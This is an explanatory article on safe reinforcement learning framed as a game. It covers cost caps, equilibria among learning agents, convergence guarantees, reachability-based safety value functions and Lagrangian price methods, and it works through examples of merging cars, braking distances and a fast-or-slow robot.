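# Game-theoretic reinforcement learning with safety constraints

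## Learning agents, safety limits and equilibria

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, walking robots, simulated cars and language models. However, behaviour that earns a high score is not necessarily safe. If a car earns points only for arriving early, it will learn to drive too fast.

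Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Game-theoretic reinforcement learning with safety constraints applies it to two kinds of danger. Some dangers come from other decision-makers, such as the driver in the next lane or a person trying to misuse a chatbot. Others involve no opponent, but a designer can invent one, such as a wind that always blows in the worst direction, and train the agent against it. Researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no party can gain by changing only its own, and they want proof that the equilibrium respects a stated safety limit and that training reaches it. Liyuan Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Certifiable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), listed both kinds of proof as lacking in the safety-critical and multi-agent settings where people most wanted to use learning algorithms.

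### One agent and its reward

The basic model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a car joining a motorway, the state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the action might be a change of speed, and the reward might measure progress. The state must contain everything that matters for what happens next. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

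A run of the policy π produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π) is its expected value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a small example to show how the values of different states are related. A corridor has three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 for the left-hand cell. These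 values take little computation because each equation involves only the cells that the agent can reach in one step.

Nobody can solve such equations exactly for a real car, so learning methods estimate the answer from experience. A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and moves them in the direction that raises J. The standard formula, in the notation of Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, is

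∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a) ],

where π depends on θ and E is the average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The update pushes hardest towards actions with a high Q. The agent does not know Q, though. It can average the returns of sampled runs, or it can train a second function to estimate Q. Methods of the latter sort go by the name actor-critic: the actor is the policy, and the critic is the estimate that steers it.

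In actor-critic training, the critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing, and the actor updates that policy using the critic's changing estimates. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the pair as a two-player game. In their simplest example, a one-step problem with reward −θ²/5, ordinary actor-critic updates circled the solution many times before settling on it. Convergence is therefore a concern even with a single agent and no safety limit.

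### A cap on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost, the sum c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … averaged over runs. The problem is then

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A policy is feasible if it keeps the cost within the cap, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. This requires little beyond standard reinforcement learning. As *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, replacing the reward with the cost in the value function gives a cost value function, which a second critic can learn.

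*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the cap d must be on the same scale as the discounted sum C(π), because many benchmark tasks cap the undiscounted total over an episode instead. Suppose a task allows a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost at that rate has a discounted sum of about 2.5, so setting d = 25 would allow ten times the intended rate of violations.

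The cap also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it even if a few of its runs go very badly. Stricter limits apply in every state, and they lead to the idea of a controlled invariant set, the states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever.

### Several agents

In a Markov game with N agents, each agent i picks an action aᵢ in state s. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) determine each agent's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. With N = 1, the model is a Markov decision process. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953, and Michael Littman began the study of reinforcement learning in them in 1994, according to *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent in Infinite-horizon Competitive Markov Games* (2021).

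When all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the policy that solves it is that agent's best response. Garrido-Merchán points out that this reduction holds only while the other policies stay fixed. During training, all the agents learn at once, so an agent that runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of a fixed environment is solving a problem that keeps changing.

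A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i. The condition is that, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Neither player's payoff therefore depends on which equilibrium training finds. In other games, payoffs can differ greatly between equilibria.

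Two other equilibrium concepts change what agents know when they choose their actions. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader first commits to a policy, anticipating that the follower will play a best response to it. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a shared random signal determines a recommended action for each agent. Each agent sees only its own recommendation, and none can gain by deviating from it alone. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations.

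### Two cars merging

Two cars reach the point where two lanes become one. Each chooses Go or Yield once, without seeing the other's choice. This is a Markov game with one state and one step, and it has the same structure as the game of chicken. In each cell, the first number is the first car's payoff.

| | Second car goes | Second car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −20, −20 | 10, 5 |
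| **First car yields** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first car goes and the second yields. The first car's payoff would drop from 10 to 0 if it yielded, and the second's would drop from 5 to −20 if it went. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The outcome in which the second car goes and the first yields is also a Nash equilibrium, by symmetry. The cars don't crash in either equilibrium.

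In a third equilibrium, both cars choose at random. If the second car goes with probability q, the first car's expected payoff is −20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 30q if it goes and 5q if it yields. The first car randomises only if these payoffs are equal, which requires q = 2/7. The same holds with the cars exchanged. Both cars therefore go with probability 4/49, so they crash in 8.2% of merges, and both yield in 51%. Each car's expected payoff is 10/7, or 1.43, which is less than even the yielding car gets in the other two equilibria.

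Raising the crash penalty lowers the crash rate, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. If each car's penalty for a crash is K, its equilibrium probability of going is 10/(15 + K). With K = 200, the crash rate falls to 0.22%.

The outcome improves if the first car can commit to an action. If it commits to Go, the second car's best response is Yield, and the payoffs are (10, 5) with no crash. If it commits to Yield, it gets 5. Committing to a random mixture never earns it more than 10, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is Go followed by Yield. Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, favour the leader-follower model partly because agents with equal standing may end up at an arbitrary one of several Nash equilibria. But the solution depends on the follower recognising the commitment and yielding. If the second car misses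 the commitment and goes in 5% of merges, the cars crash in those merges. The first car still averages 8.5, so it has no reason to stop committing to Go.

A traffic light is a correlated equilibrium. It tells one car to go and the other to yield, each with probability one half, so the cars never crash and each expects a payoff of 7.5. But correlation does not inherently favour safety. Another signal could tell both cars to go with probability 1/6, only the first with probability 5/12, and only the second with probability 5/12. A car told to go infers a 2/7 probability that the other is going too, so it gains nothing by yielding. A car told to yield knows that the other is going, so it gains nothing by going. This signal is therefore also a correlated equilibrium. Each car expects 2.92, about twice its payoff in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the cars also crash about twice as often, in one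 merge out of six.

### What it can mean for training to converge

Theorems about training often promise that it "converges". That word covers guarantees of very different strength.

The equilibrium that the cars reach depends on where they start. If they learn by policy gradient, and p and q are their current probabilities of going, the first car's payoff changes with p at the rate 10 − 35q, and the second car's changes with q at the rate 10 − 35p. If p starts above q, the difference grows until the first car always goes and the second always yields. If p starts below q, the roles are reversed. Each of the two crash-free equilibria is therefore reached from only half of the possible starting points. A local convergence theorem guarantees convergence from starting points close enough to the equilibrium, while a global one guarantees it from any starting point. The main theorem of Zheng and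 colleagues is local. It states that a suitable neighbourhood exists around a stable equilibrium but does not give its size.

Computing a Nash or correlated equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state is intractable in general. In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) therefore target a different equilibrium, one for risk-averse players who choose partly at random. They prove global convergence to this equilibrium with no special assumptions about the structure of the game, and they bound the number of samples needed.

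A second distinction is between the last iterate, which is the final policy of a training run, and the average of all policies during the run. The two can differ greatly in fictitious play, an old learning rule in which every player makes the best response each round to the opponent's record so far. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) cites a theorem that the players' records approach Nash equilibrium in almost all two-player games where one player has two actions, including the merging game. If both cars go in the first round and break ties in the same way, their records stay identical, so in every round either both go or both yield. Each car's frequency of going approaches the equilibrium value of 2/7, but the cars never play the equilibrium itself. They crash in 28.6% of rounds, compared with 8.2% in equilibrium, and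 each averages −5.71. Swenson and colleagues fix this by having each player shift gradually from best responses to random draws from its own record.

For safety, the last iterate usually matters most, because the final policy is the one deployed. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for a popular learning rule in zero-sum games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that mixes both. The best pair of policies among the first T comes within about T^(−1/6) of equilibrium whatever the payoffs, but no such bound exists for the last pair.

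A guarantee that holds only in the limit allows any behaviour in a finite run. A convergence rate bounds the error after t steps, but the bound may contain a constant that depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues stress that this constant can be arbitrarily bad. Zhang proves one of the stronger results to date, for zero-sum Markov games. The amount that the two players could gain by switching from the policies they actually play to best responses shrinks like t^(−1/4), so halving this error takes sixteen times as many steps.

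The assumption behind that rate is hard to reconcile with safety. It requires a finite bound on the expected time from any state to any other, under every pair of policies. If "wrecked" is one of the states, even the most careful drivers must eventually reach it and return from it. A game in which some policy avoids the wreck forever therefore violates the assumption. The assumption matters because, as *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) explains, learners in a general Markov game may almost never visit some states, so they cannot find equilibrium behaviour in every state. In driving, these rarely visited states are likely to include the ones just before an accident.

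D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that we should not naturally expect learners to converge to one of the usual equilibria when the game is not zero-sum, because of the computational difficulty. They prove that two standard algorithms satisfy a weaker condition in the long run, namely that at each state that keeps recurring, no agent would have gained on average by always taking any single fixed action there. The policies may never settle. In the merging game, the signal that produces a crash in one out of six merges meets this condition.

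### Two promises

Researchers in this field are trying to guarantee both that the equilibrium is safe and that training reaches it. Neither guarantee implies the other.

In the earlier merging game, two cars that learn by fictitious play from identical records never play either of the two equilibria without crashes. Garrido-Merchán gives the general reason, which is that an equilibrium is a consistency condition. Policies that meet it would be stable if the agents had them, but the condition does not guarantee that any learning process will produce them.

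The opposite failure, in which learning converges but the cars crash too often, is just as easy to construct. One neural network could drive both cars and be trained by policy gradient against a frozen copy of itself, which the designer refreshes after each step. Then p and q are always equal, and their shared value changes at the rate 10 − 35p, so it converges to 2/7 from any starting point. With a step size of 0.01, the remaining distance shrinks by 35% at every step. This is global last-iterate convergence at a known rate, but the trained cars still crash in 8.2% of merges.

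To get both safety and convergence, a designer has to put the safety limit into the game itself and then prove convergence again, because a proof for the original game may not hold for the new one. With several agents, this leads to the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each agent may switch only to policies that satisfy a shared constraint.

Even then, the two guarantees cover only the policy at the end of training, not the agent's behavior during training, which matters if it learns on a real road. Zheng's thesis gives a lower bound showing that some violation of the constraint during learning is inevitable when the agent does not know the transition rule of a constrained Markov decision process in advance.

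## Stating the safety limit: on average, in every state, or against the worst case

A proof that training ends in a safe policy is only as useful as its definition of "safe". Researchers usually cap the expected total cost of a run, require a rule to hold in every state the agent visits, or require the rule to hold even under the worst disturbance in a stated set. The choice determines which accidents the guarantee still permits, how much computation it requires, and how much performance the agent gives up.

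### A cap on the average

The cap C(π) ≤ d limits only the average cost, so 99 trips that cost nothing and one that costs 100 units meet a cap of one unit per trip. The cap also applies only to the expected cost measured from the start of a run, and Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low early costs can offset high later ones. A robot can therefore stay within its overall limit and still enter a narrow passage near people where a collision is likely. Gan and Mandal instead cap the expected future cost after every history the policy can produce, with a threshold that depends on the current state.

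With this stricter cap, the best policy may need memory. Suppose a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and both lead to room 3, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in room 1 and 1 in the other rooms. A policy that depends only on the current room can never take the risky action, because the robot may have come from room 1, so it earns nothing. If the policy can also depend on the starting room, it can take the action after room 2 and earn γ/2 on average. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. If memory is allowed and small violations of each threshold are acceptable, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

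Often the limit is on the chance of any failure at all. For example, a drone may be allowed to hit something in at most 5% of flights. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how a cost cap can enforce such a limit. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number at 0.05 is enough to meet the 5% limit. But this cap can be far too strict. A robot that falls in 1% of runs and then lies on the floor for 100 unsafe steps has an expected count of 1, twenty times the cap, although it easily meets the 5% limit.

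Mestres and colleagues trained with a smoothed version of the cost cap anyway, because the direct probability limit tended to stall learning. Their policies ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training on the hardware. They also prove that if the initial policy is safe, violations stay within a small bound throughout training with high probability. However, their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on step size and the number of simulated runs per update, so the robots' good behaviour is stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem.

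An average cap suits costs that add up, such as energy, wear or delay. It also takes little extra computation, since it adds only one constraint and one critic. It suits collisions less well, because any positive d allows some of them. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which a standard algorithm with d set to zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

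### A rule for every state, and states that are already lost

The stricter form requires h(x) ≥ 0 at every step, where x is the state and h(x) is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. This gives one constraint for every state, instead of the single constraint in the average form. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as infinitely many constraints when states are continuous.

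A strict enough limit on the cost of each step also guarantees the average cap. If no step has a cost above D, the discounted total is at most D/(1 − γ), so the average cap d holds whenever D ≤ (1 − γ)d, a condition that *MDPO* (2026) derives. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, a per-step limit of 0.25 is enough. Meeting the average cap does not guarantee that every step stays within the limit, as the trip with a cost of 100 units shows.

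One difficulty with the every-state rule is that a system can satisfy it now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Suppose a car is 20 m from an obstacle and can decelerate at 5 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. At 10 m/s that is 10 m, so the car is safe. At 15 m/s it is 22.5 m, so the car will hit the obstacle whatever the driver does, even though it has not yet broken the rule. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is 14.1 m/s.

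This is the problem of feasibility. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that break no rule now, from the feasible set, the states from which the policy will also break none later. The largest feasible set that any policy can achieve is the controlled invariant set. For the car, it contains every combination of distance D and speed v with v² ≤ 10D. No algorithm can meet a safety requirement from a state outside this set, and Li and Azizan (2024) warn in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that optimising rewards there can make training unstable.

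### The safety value function

To find the set, Li and Azizan, who build a multi-agent algorithm on it, use a safety value function. This V is different from the expected return in the previous section. For a fixed policy that visits states x₀, x₁, x₂, … from x₀ = x, it is

V(x) = the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of g^(t+1) · h(x_t) over all steps t,

where g is a discount between 0 and 1, separate from the reward discount γ. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. If the policy ever breaks the rule, some term is negative and so is V. If it never does, no term is negative, and V is zero because the discount shrinks distant terms towards zero. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are therefore exactly those that this policy keeps safe forever.

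The lowest value over the whole future is either the current term or the lowest later one, which gives the recursion

V(x) = g · min{h(x), V(next state)}.

A computer can solve this by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose two guesses differ by at most e in any state. Taking the minimum with the same h(x) cannot widen the difference, and multiplying by g shrinks it to at most g · e. The recursion is therefore a contraction, so all guesses approach the same solution. With g = 0.9, ten rounds remove at least 65% of the error.

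Without the discount factor g, the recursion may not have a unique solution. A parked car with a margin of 5 m stays in the same state, so its recursion becomes V = min{5, V}. Every number up to 5 solves this equation, including negative values, which would mean the car is bound to become unsafe. With g = 0.9, the only solution is 0.

So far the policy has been fixed. Replacing V(next state) with the highest value any action can reach gives the controlled invariant set itself. Li and Azizan prove their results for finitely many states and for systems without randomness.

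Many papers use a different discounted recursion, V(x) = (1 − g) · h(x) + g · min{h(x), V(next state)}, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its value still reflects the size of the margin, but its sign can be wrong. The table shows the car that starts at 15 m/s and brakes fully, with g = 0.9. A negative distance means the car would have come to rest beyond the obstacle's position.

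| Time | Distance h | V, Li and Azizan's recursion | V, 2019 recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | −1.64 | +0.85 |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | −1.82 | −1.28 |
| 2 s | 0 m | −2.03 | −2.25 |
| 3 s onwards | −2.5 m | −2.25 | −2.50 |

At the start, the 2019 recursion gives a positive value to a car that is certain to crash, but with g = 0.99 the value is −2.15, which has the right sign. However, for the car that starts at 10 m/s and stops with 10 m to spare, the 2019 recursion gives 11.2 with g = 0.9, while Li and Azizan's gives 0, which does not show how close the car came to crashing.

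Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe a conflict in the 2019 recursion, which needs g below 1 for stable training but close to 1 for accuracy. Their update takes the worst margin over a random number of steps and includes the current estimate for later steps only with a certain probability, so separate parameters control stability and accuracy. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method separated safe from unsafe states better than the one-step version. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead proved for continuous time that multiplying the margin by a discount both preserves the sign and gives a contraction.

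Once V is known, the agent can pursue reward inside the set, as long as it takes only actions that lead to states with V ≥ 0. Outside the set, it should limit the damage. For example, the car at 15 m/s cannot avoid the obstacle, but full braking reduces the impact speed to 5 m/s.

Researchers disagree about which measure of safety violations an agent should minimise. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) minimises the worst future violation. Ganai and colleagues object that an agent with this goal can keep committing smaller violations forever without returning to safety. They instead minimise the discounted sum of violations. They prove that, in a system without randomness, the agent then returns to the feasible set whenever it can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

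### The worst disturbance

In the braking example, the brakes always delivered 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver anything from 2.5 to 5 m/s². Braking from 10 m/s at 2.5 m/s², the car needs exactly 20 m to stop, so 10 m/s becomes the highest safe speed. The guarantee now covers wet roads, but the car must also give up speeds between 10 and 14.1 m/s on dry roads.

The worst-case form treats the disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game. Let f(x, a, w) be the next state after action a and disturbance w. Let ℓ(x) be a second margin that is zero or more when the car has reached its target, for example standing still. The Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, is then

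V(x) = min{ h(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over a of min over w of V(f(x, a, w)) } }.

In the inner maximum and minimum, the controller picks the action with the best outcome, given that the disturbance will respond with the worst one. The outer maximum lets the controller stop once it has reached the target. The outer minimum makes V negative if the car is failing now, whatever might happen later. A state has V(x) ≥ 0 if the controller can reach the target without failing first, against every disturbance in the set. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which trains neural networks to play this game, stresses that the disturbance moves after seeing the action, so the controller cannot benefit from surprise. If the task is only to avoid failure, the terms with ℓ drop out and the equation becomes V(x) = min{h(x), max over a of min over w of V(f(x, a, w))}.

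The guarantee covers only the stated set of disturbances. If ice outside that set cuts the braking to 1 m/s², the car at 10 m/s needs 50 m to stop and crashes, which does not contradict the guarantee. Designers therefore have to decide what belongs in the set. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) includes wind gusts, hostile agents and unmodeled friction. When the disturbances cannot be specified by hand, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) learns them inside a simulator that is also learned from data. A larger set protects against more disturbances but shrinks the region in which the agent may operate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, cautions that strict limits under uncertainty can be too conservative or impossible to satisfy.

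The other drawback is the amount of computation. The classical method divides the state space into a grid and solves the equation at every point. With 100 points per variable, a grid over six variables has a trillion points, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at five or six variables. Larger systems need neural networks, which approximate V and so lose the exact guarantee.

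The approximation can still be good. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a pendulum problem small enough to solve on a grid, where it recovered nearly the whole safe set, much more than two hand-designed alternatives. The paper also simulates a four-legged robot with 36 state variables while a trained adversary pushes its body with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials with no protection and in 38% with a filter that took over only at the last moment. With the paper's own filter, which limits how far V may fall in a single step, it stayed safe in all 50. This is strong evidence for acting early. But 50 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, and the adversary may not have found the worst push.

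The worst-case limit makes most sense when a single failure is unacceptable and engineers can credibly bound the disturbances. If the disturbances are mild and well understood, the every-state limit sacrifices less performance.

### When chance makes every state risky

Random noise can make the every-state rule impossible to satisfy. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation, whatever the agent does. The agent then has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, and a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000. It can't stay safe forever from any starting state, so the controlled invariant set is empty.

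This situation is common because engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which allows arbitrarily large shocks. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system exposed to unbounded shocks eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1, and therefore limits its guarantees to a finite number of steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that the systems it studies have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that, with probability 1, they never leave once inside.

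Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. Their method, RESPO, learns a reachability estimation function φ(x), the probability that a run from x ever enters an unsafe state. It satisfies

φ(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise φ(x) = the average of φ(next state).

The safety value function does not carry over so easily, because the order of averaging and taking the minimum matters. If h(x) is 5 and the next state's value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, averaging first gives the minimum of 5 and 5, which is 5. Taking the minimum first gives the average of 0 and 5, which is 2.5.

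RESPO uses the φ of a safest policy to weight its two goals. Where φ is 0, the agent maximises reward and must avoid all violations. Where φ is 1, it only minimises the expected cost of violations. In between, it mixes the two goals in proportion. Ganai and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems if the critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then φ, and finally the penalty weight on violations. In their experiments, rewards dropped when φ learned faster or slower than this order requires.

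In their 2023 simulations, RESPO gave the best balance of reward and safety among the methods they compared. On one navigation task, a method that ignores randomness earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. However, φ can differ from the lowest achievable chance of a violation for two reasons. First, training discounts φ, so with a factor of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead counts as only 37% likely. Second, RESPO defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not have the lowest chance of a violation. If one policy always causes a scrape of cost 1 and another causes a crash of cost 20 in 10% of runs, RESPO treats the first as safest and sets φ to 1.

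More recent work lets the designer set the probability directly. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) minimises cost while requiring the agent to reach its target without failing with probability at least p. The method first identifies the states from which the agent can meet this requirement, a form of feasibility that allows for noise. Training provably converges to a locally optimal policy for a substitute objective. In simulation, the trained agents met the requirement more often than agents trained with earlier methods, and at lower cost.

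## One agent treated as two players: a price on violations or a separate safety agent

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number, so they cannot directly enforce a cap on another, such as C(π) ≤ d. A designer can add a second player to enforce the cap. In the more common design, this player penalises the policy for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty until the policy respects the cap. In the other, the second player is a separate agent that can take control from the first. Both designs turn a one-agent problem into a game, even if the agent faces no opponent in its environment.

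### The price game

For a price λ ≥ 0, known as a Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The policy player chooses π to make L large, and the price player chooses λ to make it small. Suppose the price player moves second. If the policy exceeds the cap, raising λ without limit drives L to minus infinity. If the policy is within the cap, the lowest possible L is J(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest J(π) among those within the cap, which is the solution of the original problem.

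Learning is easier in the opposite order, with the price set first. Once λ is fixed, L is an ordinary return with reward r − λc, plus a constant, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes relatively small changes to existing code. But when the price comes first, the lowest value the price player can secure may be above the constrained optimum, though never below it. The difference is called the duality gap.

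For a single agent, the gap is zero. The proof describes a policy by how often it does things. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Return and cost are then weighted sums,

J = Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a) and C = Σ c(s, a) μ(s, a).

The frequencies must also add up. If ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, then for every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

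where the last sum runs over all s and a. Any non-negative μ that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which picks a in s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for s. Everything here is linear in μ, so the constrained problem is a linear programme, as Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, point out.

Linearity means that any two policies can be blended. If one has cost 0 and return 0 and another has cost 1 and return 1, some policy has cost 0.5 and return 0.5. Let F(d) be the best return under the cap d. Blending the best policies for two caps meets the average of the caps and earns the average of the returns, so F is concave. If some policy keeps its cost strictly below d, a straight line with a finite slope λ* touches the curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Every policy therefore satisfies

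J(π) ≤ F(d) + λ*(C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy can raise L(π, λ*) above F(d), so the gap is zero. The argument fails when several agents randomise independently, because they cannot always produce the blend. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a positive gap.

The slope λ* is the equilibrium price. If some policy stays below the cap by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the gap between the optimal policy's return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. This bound appears in Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. The bound grows as ξ shrinks, so a cap that the agent can barely meet may need a very high price.

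### Fast or slow

Suppose a robot chooses once between Fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, and Slow, with reward 0 and cost 0. The cap on expected cost is 0.5. If the robot picks Fast with probability p, then

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.5) = p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ.

The agent's best response is always Fast when the price λ is below 1 and always Slow when it is above 1. The price player's best response is the highest price allowed when p is above 0.5 and zero when p is below 0.5. The point p = 0.5 and λ = 1 is the only one where neither player can gain by changing alone, so it is the saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, of this zero-sum game.

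Even with the right price, training can produce a policy that violates the constraint. At λ = 1, every p gives L = 0.5, so training the policy at this fixed price may produce one that always goes fast, at twice the permitted cost. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a correct fixed price solves the problem. The policy has to reach p = 0.5 through the game.

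The obvious way to play is for both players to take gradient steps of size η at the same time:

p ← p + η(1 − λ) and λ ← λ + η(p − 0.5).

Each of these steps is at a right angle to the line from the saddle to the current point, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the distance from the saddle by √(1 + η²). With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. The players circle the saddle once in about 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles in about 139. Halving the step size only slows the growth, so the distance doubles in about 555 steps.

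If training starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 1, p reaches one of its limits, 0 or 1, after about 340 steps. The players then repeat the same cycle forever. λ swings between about 0.46 and 1.54, and the robot alternates between always going fast and always going slow.

### A safe average of unsafe policies

The average policy in this run is nearly perfect, although about half the individual policies exceed the cap. Every update adds η(p − 0.5) to the price, so the total change in the price equals η times the total excess cost so far. Since the price never moves more than about 0.54 from its starting value, the average of p over the first 10,000 steps is within 0.001 of 0.5.

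Many theorems about price methods cover only this average. To get the guarantee they offer, an engineer would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that relying on such a mixture is dangerous, since the chosen policy may break the limit badly. Averaging the policies into one works in the robot example but not with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. In practice, engineers deploy the final policy, which these theorems don't cover.

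Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its body below a height limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it but made no progress. They also found that an established set of benchmark tasks used extreme limits, chosen to avoid such oscillations. Good results on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a limit that conflicts with the reward.

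### Four ways to stop the cycling

With **optimistic steps**, each player replaces the current gradient with a guess at the next one, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This bends the path inwards. In the robot example with η = 0.1, the distance to the saddle halves about every 137 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the players update the frequencies μ directly. They also prove that making only one player optimistic does not help in some games, so changing only the price update and keeping the policy's learning algorithm does not always work.

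**Damped prices.** The ordinary price depends only on the accumulated excess cost, so it is still high when the policy has already returned to the cap. A PID controller, a standard tool for thermostats and motors, adds a term for the current excess and another for its rate of change. In the robot example, adding just the current excess to the price halves the distance to the saddle about every 15 steps, much faster than optimism does, even though only the price rule has changed. If the current excess is multiplied by 0.1 instead of 1, the correction nearly cancels the outward spiral but leaves the players circling.

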